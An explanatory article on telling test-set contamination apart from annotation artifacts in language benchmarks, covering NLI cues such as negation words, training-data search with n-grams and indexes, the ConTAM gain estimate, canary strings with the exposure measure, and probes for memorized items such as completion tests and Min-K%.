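# Telling Test-Set Contamination from Annotation Artifacts in Language Benchmarks

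## Two explanations for a high score and what each predicts

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure and compare language models. Its makers usually divide it into a training split for learning the task and a test split held back for scoring. The score is normally the share of test items the model gets right, and people read it as a measure of some ability, such as reading or arithmetic. The score is misleading when the right answers came from something other than that ability. This can happen through *test-set contamination*, where the model's training data contained test items or close versions of them. It can also happen through an *annotation artifact*, a pattern left by the way people wrote the dataset that lets a model predict the correct answer without doing the intended task.

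We can't tell the two explanations apart from the score alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms for column names, so the correct names appeared only in a description of the database. One copy never received that description, in training or in testing, and still got 93.5% of the table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for the copy that had it. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the behavior of the copy without the description both as memorization and as exploiting patterns in the data, and the 93.5% score is consistent with either explanation.

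### How instructions to annotators produce cues

Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI). The task is to say whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used NLI benchmark, the Stanford corpus or SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs, including 10,000 in the test split. About 2,500 online workers wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

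One of the captions was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The corpus pairs it with these hypotheses:

- Definitely true, so entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- Possibly true, so neutral: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- Definitely false, so contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

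*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this item because it shows three habits at once. The worker dropped the sexes and kept a vague count of people to write something certainly true, added a purpose to write something that might be true, and put in "not" to write something false. These are sensible ways to get through a repetitive job, and all three labels are correct. But when such habits recur across half a million pairs, a hypothesis's wording can help predict its label. For example, a hypothesis with "nobody" or "no" in it is probably a contradiction, whatever the premise was.

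Here the word "not" is a *cue*, meaning a word, length, style or pattern through which an artifact reveals the answer. Length can also be a cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, since adding a purpose or reason to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer. About half of those with five or fewer tokens are entailments, many of which workers seem to have made by deleting words from the premise. Every word comes from the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

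Some cues come from the instructions given to workers. Bowman and colleagues showed them a sample caption, about two dogs running through a field, with a sample answer for each label. The sample answer for contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch." *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports that 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions in the part of SNLI it analyzed. The sample answer for entailment mentioned animals outdoors, and "animals" and "outdoors" both became cues for entailment.

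Proebsting and Poliak also gave SNLI's instructions to language models in place of human workers. GPT-4 wrote roughly 45,000 contradictions, and more than 10,000 of them contained the phrase "swimming in a pool". A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses did even better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. The cues seem to come more from the task than from the individual writer, although GPT-4 may well have seen SNLI during training and learned some of its patterns there.

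Reading items one at a time won't reveal an artifact, because an artifact is a skew across the whole collection and each item is still correct. The usual way to detect one is a *partial-input baseline*, the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested without some necessary part of each item. For NLI, the missing part is the premise. On SNLI, the classifier still gets about two thirds of the labels right, compared with one third for guessing. An item that such a classifier labels correctly is called *cue-solvable*.

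### What counts as contamination

Researchers define contamination differently, so a claim about it should state exactly what the training data contained. Everyone agrees that the bamboo-sticks item is contaminated if the training data included a word-for-word copy of the SNLI test file, with premise, hypothesis and label together.

A web page might instead contain the two sentences without the label. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) generally does not count this as contamination. It defines contamination as a leak that gives some signal for the correct label, and classes training on bare test inputs as transductive learning, an older practice that is done openly. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) does count it, calling it "text contamination" and reserving "text-label contamination"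 for copies that include the answer. Under the definition given at the start, it is also contamination, though a weaker kind, because the model could have memorized the item from that page but has to get the answer elsewhere.

Paraphrases and translations restate a test item in different words. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that training on translated test sets raises scores on the English originals. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched publicly available training data for the model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Their definition is broad enough to include training examples that pose a more general version of the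 problem. For an exercise such as flattening a nested list, that includes a good deal of ordinary teaching material.

The training data may also contain only the source text. SNLI's premises come from an earlier collection of captions, Flickr30k, so a model could have been trained on the bamboo caption without any of the three hypotheses. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) lists source text as a form of contamination, but *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which checks multiple-choice questions against web pages, does not flag a page that contains only the knowledge behind a question. Source text is not a test item or a close version of one, but it is easy to mistake for one in a search. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) searched public training data for items from ANLI, a harder NLI benchmark whose early rounds take their premises from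 Wikipedia. The search found the premises of 72% of the first round's items. Annotators wrote the hypotheses for the benchmark, and long ones turned up only 1 to 4% of the time.

Exposure to a benchmark's *training* split is a separate matter. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call it task contamination and compare a model that has seen three math questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The second model may be able to answer another such question by pattern completion alone. Palavalli and colleagues found that extra training on a benchmark's test items often raised GPT-2 Large's scores no more than training on similar items from outside the test split.

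None of these forms necessarily changes the score. A model has *memorized* an item when it has stored the item or its answer and can reproduce it. It *exploits* the item when the stored copy changes its answer, and so its score. *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) studied the difference in controlled experiments and found memorization without exploitation in several models. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) even reports that models did worse on memorized items than on the rest. However, the two sets contain different questions, and the memorized ones may simply have been harder.

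### A property of the benchmark or of one pairing

An artifact is present in the test items regardless of which model is tested, and any model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction can benefit from it. Contamination depends on both the model and the benchmark, since SNLI's test split can be in one model's training data but not in that of another model whose developers filtered it out. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) describes exposure separately for each model and example, which makes sense because a training set may contain some test items but not others.

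A *reference model*, which as far as anyone can tell has not seen the benchmark, is useful for comparison. If a suspect model beats it by much more on this benchmark than on similar ones, contamination is a possible explanation. The comparison can miss an artifact entirely, because the artifact could have helped both models.

In practice the line blurs in two places. Old benchmarks have had time to reach nearly everyone's training data, so a pattern common to many models need not come from an artifact. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from the items of MNLI, a successor to SNLI with texts from many genres. All the systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI they kept 14 to 29%. A gap that turns up in systems from so many developers suggests something about MNLI, but MNLI is also old and widely copied, and shared exposure could have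 produced the same gap. It took further tests to decide between the two. (One system, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI in a smaller sample. An artifact is available to every model, and some may depend on it much less.)

The other complication is that models can learn the cue from different sources. A classifier fine-tuned on SNLI's training split learns it there. A general-purpose language model must have learned it elsewhere, and copies of that training split on the web are an obvious possibility. In that case, the model would have learned the cue from the benchmark without any test items leaking.

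To fix an artifact, the benchmark's authors have to rewrite items until the cue no longer predicts the label. Deleting the items that contain the cue does not work well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, which is a new artifact. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. To fix contamination, the authors have to replace the items, and developers have to filter test items out of their training data. Authors can also place a *canary string*, a unique string, in benchmark files to make the files easier to filter out, or to detect later if nobody did. But when Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filtering methods on the semantic duplicates they had found, no method removed more than 6.5% of them.

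Applying the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. Filtering the training data does not remove cues such as "not" from the test items. New items written under the old instructions contain the same cues, as GPT-4's hypotheses did. Even if a benchmark's cues are perfectly balanced, models can still memorize it once its files are on the web.

### Competence and background knowledge

Models also get items right because they can do the task, which is what the score should measure. For example, a model can infer that the woman in the caption takes money because she is selling sticks, so the claim that she takes none is false.

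Background knowledge is the remaining source. It plays little part in the bamboo item, because no other text discusses that woman, but it matters a great deal when the hypothesis is a claim about the world. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) use the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", which follows from the premise that Bush was governor of Texas. They then replace the premise with one stating only that Bush resided in Texas, which does not entail the hypothesis. On a set of items altered this way, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly claim entailment when they already treated the hypothesis as true. These models are old and the size of the effect may have changed, but the mechanism, in which a model answers from background knowledge and neglects the premise, is general.

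*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) traces this bias to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and hypothesis-only bias to artifacts in the dataset. The two can look identical in a test because either lets a model answer without the premise. Answering from background knowledge is not always a fault. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models could answer many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, directly from their background knowledge of biomedicine. That is the intended ability in a test of biomedical knowledge, but in a reading test it lets a model answer without using the passage.

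All of these sources can act on the same item. A model may have seen the bamboo contradiction in training, may associate "not" with contradiction, and may also be able to work out the answer. If any one of these were removed, the other two would still produce the right label, so the evaluator would see no change. For the same reason, a model may be able to answer many more items from a cue than it would miss without one.

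### What each explanation predicts

Most tests for contamination and artifacts either sort the existing items into groups or change the items and run the model again. A *contrast set* is a test item together with slightly edited versions whose correct answers typically differ from the original's. A *fresh item* is one written after the training data for every model under test was collected. The table gives the prediction for each source of correct answers, assuming it is the only one.

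| What the evaluator examines | Memorization predicts | Cue use predicts | Competence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items whose text turns up in the training data, or which the model can recite | Higher accuracy than on unseen items | No difference, if both groups carry cues equally often | No difference, if both groups are equally hard |
| Items that a classifier trained on part of the input gets right | No difference from other items | Higher accuracy than on other items | No difference, if both groups are equally hard |
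| Reworded item, same answer | Accuracy falls if recall depends on the wording, otherwise holds | Accuracy holds if the cue survives, otherwise falls | Accuracy holds |
| Edit that flips the answer but keeps the cue | The old answer, now wrong | The old answer, now wrong | The new answer, correct |
| Fresh item with the cue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Fresh item without the cue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |

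The rows that sort existing items by exposure or by cue compare different questions, so the "equally hard" condition is difficult to meet. Items that can be solved from cues are often easier for legitimate reasons too. For example, "animal" is a more general word than "dog", and a model that understands this deserves the point. Balepur and colleagues note that in multiple-choice tests, a strong model can sometimes infer the missing question from the answer choices and then answer it properly, which takes more than picking up a shallow cue.

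The prediction for reworded items depends on how memorization is defined. Nwadike and colleagues define it as near-exact reproduction that survives only small changes of wording, so a paraphrase should break it. Singh's experiment suggests otherwise. Singh gave models extra training on private facts needed to solve certain programming tasks, then compared each model's accuracy on those tasks with that of a twin trained on the facts for other tasks. The exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 on a paraphrase. The paraphrased tasks still required the same stored fact, which made the gain more likely to survive. Even so, the result shows that a model can pass a rewording test when contamination has raised its score.

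An edit that flips the correct answer is a good way to detect a lack of competence, but it does little to identify the cause. If the bamboo premise is changed to "A woman giving away bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock", the hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of her sticks becomes true. A model that memorized the original item will still answer "contradiction", and so will a model that reacts to "not". Background knowledge can also keep a model's answer from changing, as with the hypothesis about George Bush.

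Fresh items that keep the cue separate memorization from cue use most cleanly. A model cannot have memorized an item that did not exist when its training data were collected, so memorization can't help it on these items, but the cue still can. No other change in the table separates the two explanations without a further condition about the wording. Competence also predicts success on these items, so the evaluator needs fresh items without the cue as well. Suppose a model scores 90% on the published items. If it scores 89% on fresh items with the cue and 70% on fresh items without it, it was probably using the cue. If it scores 70% on both, memorization is the better explanation, and if it stays near 90% on both, competence is.

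That inference needs fresh items as hard as the old ones. Braun reports that GSM1k, a new counterpart to the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, was built to match it on how often people solve the problems, how many steps a solution takes and how large the answers are. Even with matched difficulty, the comparison can miss one kind of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy might also rise on new items in MuSR's style, and the evaluator would then attribute the gain to cues or competence.

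A fall in accuracy after an edit does not by itself prove contamination or shortcut use, though evaluators often report it as proof of one or the other. As the table shows, memorization and cue use both predict a fall for several kinds of edit. A rewording can both spoil recall and delete the cue. The edited item may also be harder, or its new label may be wrong, and then even a competent model loses points. Unusual input can also push a model toward one answer whatever the item. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the items, up from 52%. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, and 49% after a correction for this preference.

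Checking which items lost accuracy helps distinguish the two explanations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reason that if a model copes with missing nouns because it memorized items, accuracy should fall less on items in its training data than on others. If it copes by using cues, accuracy should fall less on cue-solvable items, whether or not the model has seen them, and that advantage should vanish once the edit removes the words that carry the cue. If an edit flips the correct answer, the differences reverse, and accuracy should fall more on memorized items than on unseen ones.

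## Searching the training data and using canary strings

An evaluator can search a model's training data for the test items if the developer has published it, as with the Pile, a 1.3-terabyte text collection used to train the Pythia models. Most developers keep their data private, so the evaluator has to rely on web pages instead, or on a canary string if the benchmark contains one.

### Running the search

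Web copies of a benchmark often differ from the original file in small ways, so many evaluators start by *normalizing* both texts (converting them to lower case and removing punctuation). This doesn't always help. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four measures of overlap, and the two without normalization worked better for the Pythia models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

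The search then looks for *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that the item and the corpus share. Long n-grams miss copies with a few words changed, while short ones match common phrases. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that some well-known filters from 2020 used 13-grams. Singh and colleagues tried lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and found that 8 worked best in almost all cases. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of the items shared at least one 8-token run with the training data of the Llama 1 models, but only 33.8% shared a 10-token run. They also found that an n-gram was worth counting even if it occurred only once in the corpus.

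The evaluator should search for each field of an item separately (premise, hypothesis and label, or passage, question and answer) and then check whether the matches come from the same document. A match on the bamboo-sticks premise alone may be just the original photo caption. The same problem affects some widely quoted figures. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40.1% of the items sampled from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, are contaminated in a large web corpus called DCLM-baseline. But for reading benchmarks the search covered only the passages, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The rate was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another from the same quarter, probably because one crawl picked up far more Wikipedia text than the other. That difference is not evidence about whether SQuAD's questions leaked.

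To decide what counts as a match, Xu and colleagues cut each text into overlapping 50-character windows, one starting at each word, and compute the share of windows that occur anywhere in the corpus. They call an item clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. The bamboo premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock.", is 67 characters long and gives four windows. Suppose a web page has the same sentence with "wooden dock" in place of "loading dock". The first two windows still match, so the share is 50% and the premise is suspicious. If the page instead has "two women" in place of "two men", every window contains the change, so the share is zero and the premise counts as clean.

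Short sentences cause the opposite error, because they can match text that has nothing to do with the benchmark. "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a question in the benchmark CSQA, and it also appears in a web page of unrelated sentences. NLI hypotheses are especially prone to this error. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." is 50 characters long, so it gives a single window and can only score 0% or 100%. A shorter hypothesis doesn't fill one window, so the evaluator has to search for the whole sentence. A hypothesis like "The man is asleep" will turn up in any large corpus, whether or not the corpus contains SNLI.

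For these reasons the evaluator should read a sample of the matches in context. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort their dirty items. In the first crawl of 2025, 58% of them appeared with the question and the correct answer just as in the benchmark, and another 6.2% had the answer written out in a sentence. A further 30.2% appeared without the answer, and 3% were accidental matches. Many copies came from sources other than the benchmark's own files. For example, a question about what a red-tailed hawk is likely to swoop down on reached the Pile through a research paper that quoted it and gave the answer, a gecko.

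Some matches remain doubtful even after an evaluator reads them. One GSM8K problem asks about "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest text in Llama 1's training data has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. Singh and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a coincidence, partly because the two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. The training text could be a variant of the same exercise, but the evaluator would need to see the surrounding page to be sure.

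### Open indexes and web search

Scanning terabytes of text for every query would take too long, so evaluators use an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) covers 5 trillion tokens with a 35-terabyte index, and can count an n-gram or retrieve the documents that contain it. Infini-gram mini compresses its index to 44% of the size of the text. It covers 46 terabytes of text from the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three crawls from January to March 2025, and anyone can query it through a web page or an API. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string takes between 8 and 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

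The smaller index finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it misses copies with small differences. Unlike the original index, it also can't efficiently find documents that contain two given strings, such as a premise and its hypothesis. The evaluator has to retrieve the documents that contain one string and search them for the other.

Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks this way. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were dirty, as were 32.6% of those from the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. The rate for GSM8K was 0.2% in DCLM-baseline, 5.5% in the first crawl of 2025 and 0.8% in the next crawl. A rate therefore applies only to the benchmark and corpus it was measured on, and can't be used for a model trained on a different corpus.

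If the training data are closed, the evaluator can search the open web, as BenchMarker does for multiple-choice questions. A hit shows that the item was available to anyone who crawled that page, but not that the developer crawled it or that the page survived filtering. Pages posted after the model's training cutoff are irrelevant. Pages also disappear, and search engines don't index everything, so an empty result is weak evidence that the item never leaked. Searching an open crawl has the same limits when the model was trained on private data.

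### Checking whether flagged items raised the score

The choice of matching rule can reverse a result. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 items from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best ending for a short passage, and found none that were contaminated in the Pile. Singh and colleagues searched the same corpus for the same benchmark and found substantial contamination. They included the correct ending in the search, looked for runs of 8 tokens, and flagged an item once roughly a fifth of its tokens matched. Both results are valid under their own rules, so a contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

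Singh and colleagues propose choosing between rules by whether models do better on the items each rule flags. Their method, ConTAM, computes an *estimated performance gain*, which is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the unflagged items. Suppose a model gets 70% of 1,000 items right and a rule flags 300 of them. If the model gets 65% of the other 700 right, the estimated gain is 5 points. To check that the gain isn't noise, ConTAM divides it by a standard error. This is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of unflagged items. In the example, the standard error is 0.458/√700, or about 1.7 points, so the ratio is 2.9. The evaluator repeats the calculation for different thresholds and keeps the one with the highest ratio. That threshold differs by model and benchmark.

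They applied this to four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models on 13 benchmarks. The best measure overall was the length of the longest run of tokens that an item shares with the corpus, divided by the item's length. The other three measures add up all the matching runs, so an item can get a high score from short matches in unrelated documents, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in a GSM8K problem. The longest-run measure showed a significant gain for 54 pairs of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the others. For GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and MBPP, only this measure showed any significant gain. Allowing a few mismatched tokens inside a run made almost no difference.

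For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains were 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Developers had usually reported effects close to zero, which Singh and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen rules. On COPA and SIQA, two commonsense benchmarks, no model gained anything, even though up to about half the items matched the corpus.

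These comparisons are between different items, though, and Singh and colleagues point out that a rule may just flag the easy ones. Big Bench Hard seems especially prone to this because it pools many tasks. If the wording of an easier task happens to match the corpus more often, ConTAM will show a gain without any memorization. Artifacts can produce the same result. If stock phrases are common on the web and also predict the label, the flagged items will be the ones solvable from cues, and the model will do better on them for that reason. A reference model is a useful check. If it shows the same gap between flagged and unflagged items, the gap comes from the items themselves.

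ConTAM also can't make a useful comparison when a rule flags nearly every item, because too few unflagged items remain. If a rule flags many items and ConTAM finds no gain, either the matches were meaningless or the model didn't benefit from them. For the Pythia models on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, the loosest setting could flag up to about 90% of the items with no significant gain, and ConTAM can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't detect paraphrases, because it relies on matching text.

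### How canary strings work

A canary string is a way to prepare for these problems before a benchmark is released. It works in four steps:

1. The authors generate a long random string that should exist nowhere else.
2. They put it in every file of the benchmark, because a copy of a single file has to carry the string too. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022, has one in each task.
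3. Developers search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it.
4. After a model's release, anyone can ask the model for the string. If it produces the right one, at least one document with the string got through.

According to the blog post *reasons to care about canary strings*, many later benchmarks made their own canaries by adding to BIG-bench's, so that a filter for the original would also catch them. This only works if developers choose to run that filter. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries don't stop a developer who wants the benchmark in the training data.

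Asking for the string is a crude test, since a model can have learned it partially and still fail to write it out. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a finer measure called *exposure*. It compares the canary with all the other strings that the authors could have picked in the same format, ranked by how likely the model finds them:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

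In one of their experiments, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit strings, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. After training, the model assigned the canary a higher probability than any other candidate, so its rank was 1. Since log₂(1) is 0, the exposure was about 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, it would have been about 19.9 bits. A string the model had never seen would have a random rank, typically near the middle, and an exposure of about 1 bit.

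Even at the maximum, the model might not have recited the canary. The most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the canary starts with 2, so choosing the most likely digit at every step would have produced a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the formula but, for this reason, measures recitation separately.

A canary like BIG-bench's has too many possible values to rank them all. Carlini and colleagues instead draw a random sample of alternatives, find the share that are at least as probable under the model as the canary, and take −log₂ of that share. If one alternative in 1,000 is at least as probable, the exposure is about 10 bits. If none is, the exposure is too high to measure directly from the sample, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to the sampled values. This method requires the probability that the model assigns to a given string.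 Many commercial services don't provide it, so testers can often only ask the model for the canary.

How often a model must see a canary to memorize it varies widely. Carlini and colleagues found that four insertions were enough for full memorization in a small translation model. They also tested the model behind Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on a billion word sequences. Inserting a canary 10,000 times produced an exposure of only 10 bits, far too low for anyone to extract the string. These numbers won't carry over to today's much larger models, but they show that a model can train on a canary and be unable to recite it.

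### Detecting a canary that is slightly wrong

A model may also recite a canary with a character or two wrong, so an evaluator needs a rule for near misses. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gives one. The benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names, and its canary is 28 characters long. The detector first looks for the exact string, ignoring case and spacing. It then slides a 28-character window along the model's output and counts the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn each window into the canary. The similarity is 1 minus the number of edits divided by 28, and the detector flags any window that scores at least 0.85, which allows up to four edits.

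Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 strings of model-written text produced without the canary in the prompt. It flagged none, and the highest similarity was 0.308. That is a wide margin for ordinary text, but the detector could still flag a model that guesses the canary. The first 22 characters are the benchmark's name and the word "canary" with hyphens, and only the last six look random. A model that had learned the naming convention could write the first part and make up the rest. If those six are hexadecimal digits, it would get at least two right about one time in 20, and two are enough for a flag. A longer random part would fix this.

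The benchmark has a public and a private split. The canary is attached to the private items and also appears in the public code repository, but Morla and colleagues left it out of the public items so that those could serve as clean text for measuring false alarms. They reason that a model that recites the canary may have trained on the repository, which is ordinary contamination, but that if its developers never had access to the repository, the private split must have leaked. It's hard to establish that a developer who crawls the web never collected a public repository. A model's training data could also include copies of the public items without including the canary.

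A more basic problem is that the detector scans the results people submit to the leaderboard. The benchmark records only a decision, a score and sometimes a yes-or-no flag, so even a model that could reproduce the canary has almost no opportunity to do so. The maintainers would have to ask for the canary separately. Morla and colleagues themselves call the canary a tripwire and say it is not a contamination test.

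### What developers filter and which models recite the BIG-bench canary

Google does not filter on canary strings. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed this, and that the company uses other methods to remove benchmark data. The post describes those methods as weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued in reply that they are stronger, because they search for the benchmark questions themselves and so catch copies that have lost the canary, which a canary filter would miss. However, such a search covers only the benchmarks that the developer has thought to include. The commenter would prefer to use both.

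Anthropic's published statements are harder to interpret. The system cards (reports released with new models) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each have a section on decontamination. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company removes benchmark data from its training corpus but regards some leakage as inevitable, and checks for its effects benchmark by benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists no section on decontamination. Its account of the training data mentions "deduplication and classification" but not canaries. The card also includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Since it reports results on that benchmark with web search, the blocklist is presumably meant to stop the model from looking up answers during the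 test, not to keep them out of the training data.

At least five well-known models have recited the BIG-bench canary: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (*reasons to care about canary strings*). *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives a first-hand account of Gemini 3 Pro reliably producing the string and encourages readers to repeat the test. Newer models have since replaced all five, and there seem to be no public reports on whether their successors recite it.

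That author concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The canary alone doesn't establish this, though it may be true. A correct recitation shows that the model trained on some document containing the string, since nobody could guess it. That document may have been a BIG-bench task file, a file from a later benchmark that reused the string, or one of the blog posts about evaluations that contain it. Even if it was a task file, the model may not have memorized the answers or exploited them. The evaluator has to examine the individual items to find out.

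A model that fails to produce the canary string may still have been trained on test items. People who copy questions into quizzes, papers and forum posts usually leave out the canary, so a developer who filters on it removes the official files but keeps those copies, which can contain many test items. The string may also have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to reproduce it, or the developer may have trained the model to decline such requests.

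Neither outcome has any bearing on annotation artifacts, because the cues stay in the test items whatever developers filter.

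## Probing a model for memorized items without its training data

An evaluator who can't see a model's training data can still test whether the model has memorized particular items. In the four common kinds of probe, the evaluator asks the model to finish an item, asks it to fill in a hidden part of one, measures the probability the model assigns to an item's text, or compares the probability of the items in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. The first two need only the model's written output, while the other two need the probabilities it assigns to text. A model can show clear signs of memorization on these probes even if memorization hasn't raised its benchmark score.

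### Completing an item from its beginning

In a completion probe, the evaluator gives the model the first part of an item and compares its continuation with the real ending. For example, the evaluator could give the model the first eight of the bamboo-sticks caption's 13 words, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two", and compare its continuation with "men on a loading dock".

The strictest scoring rule is exact match, which requires the continuation to begin with the true remainder, ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization. ROUGE-L is more lenient. For two texts of the same length, it is the share of words that appear in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the model writes "men at a loading dock", four of the five words match in order, so the score is 0.8. Evaluators often treat a score of 0.75 or higher as a sign of memorization, and this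 continuation would meet that threshold.

*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) runs the probe twice on each item, once with a general instruction to complete the text and once with a guided instruction, which adds that the text comes from a dataset and that the completion must match the original exactly. If the guided completions are much closer to the originals, the model has probably seen the dataset, because an easily guessed ending should be easy to guess under both instructions. The method scores closeness with ROUGE-L, with BLEURT (a trained measure of similarity in meaning), or by having GPT-4 judge the match.

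### Guessing a hidden word or a wrong option

Deng and colleagues devised a probe called TS-Guessing, which hides a small part of the item. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied two versions of it to 513 MMLU questions and six models. In one, the model sees the question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and must write the missing option. It succeeds if at least half of the tokens overlap with the original. In the other, the longest content word of the question is hidden, and the model must supply it exactly. A question counts as contaminated if the model succeeds on either version.

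A model can sometimes reconstruct a wrong option it has never seen, so its success rate without contamination may be higher than the near-zero rate this test assumes. For example, some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true, and their options are the four combinations of "True" and "False". Anyone who sees three of them can write the fourth. The baseline for the word version, about 0.002%, is also too low because it treats every word in the vocabulary as equally likely. In the bamboo caption, "loading" is one of the longest words, and "on a ___ dock" is enough to guess it.

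*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the option version on newly written questions about machine learning and finance. Three models still guessed a few of the hidden options, probably because some sets of options follow a pattern. Their success rates were much higher on three existing benchmarks. That gap is better evidence of memorization than the raw rates, although the older options may also have been easier to guess.

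### Scoring an item's likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. The simplest score is the average log-probability over the whole text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens. They reasoned that unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and that text it has trained on contains fewer. For a text x, the score is

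Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

Suppose the bamboo caption has 15 tokens, so the score uses the three with the lowest probabilities. If a model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02, the natural logarithms are about −6.9, −4.6 and −3.9, and the score is their average, −5.1. A model that has trained on the caption might assign them 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, for a score of −2.3. The evaluator flags texts that score above a threshold, and to choose that threshold needs some texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

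A token can have a low probability just because many words could plausibly come next. Min-K%++ allows for this by replacing each log-probability with

z = (log p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by how likely the model considers each one (*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the full definition). "Bamboo" may be improbable after "A woman selling", but if everything else is improbable there too, its z is not especially low. A newer variant, *Gap-K%* (2026), looks at the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

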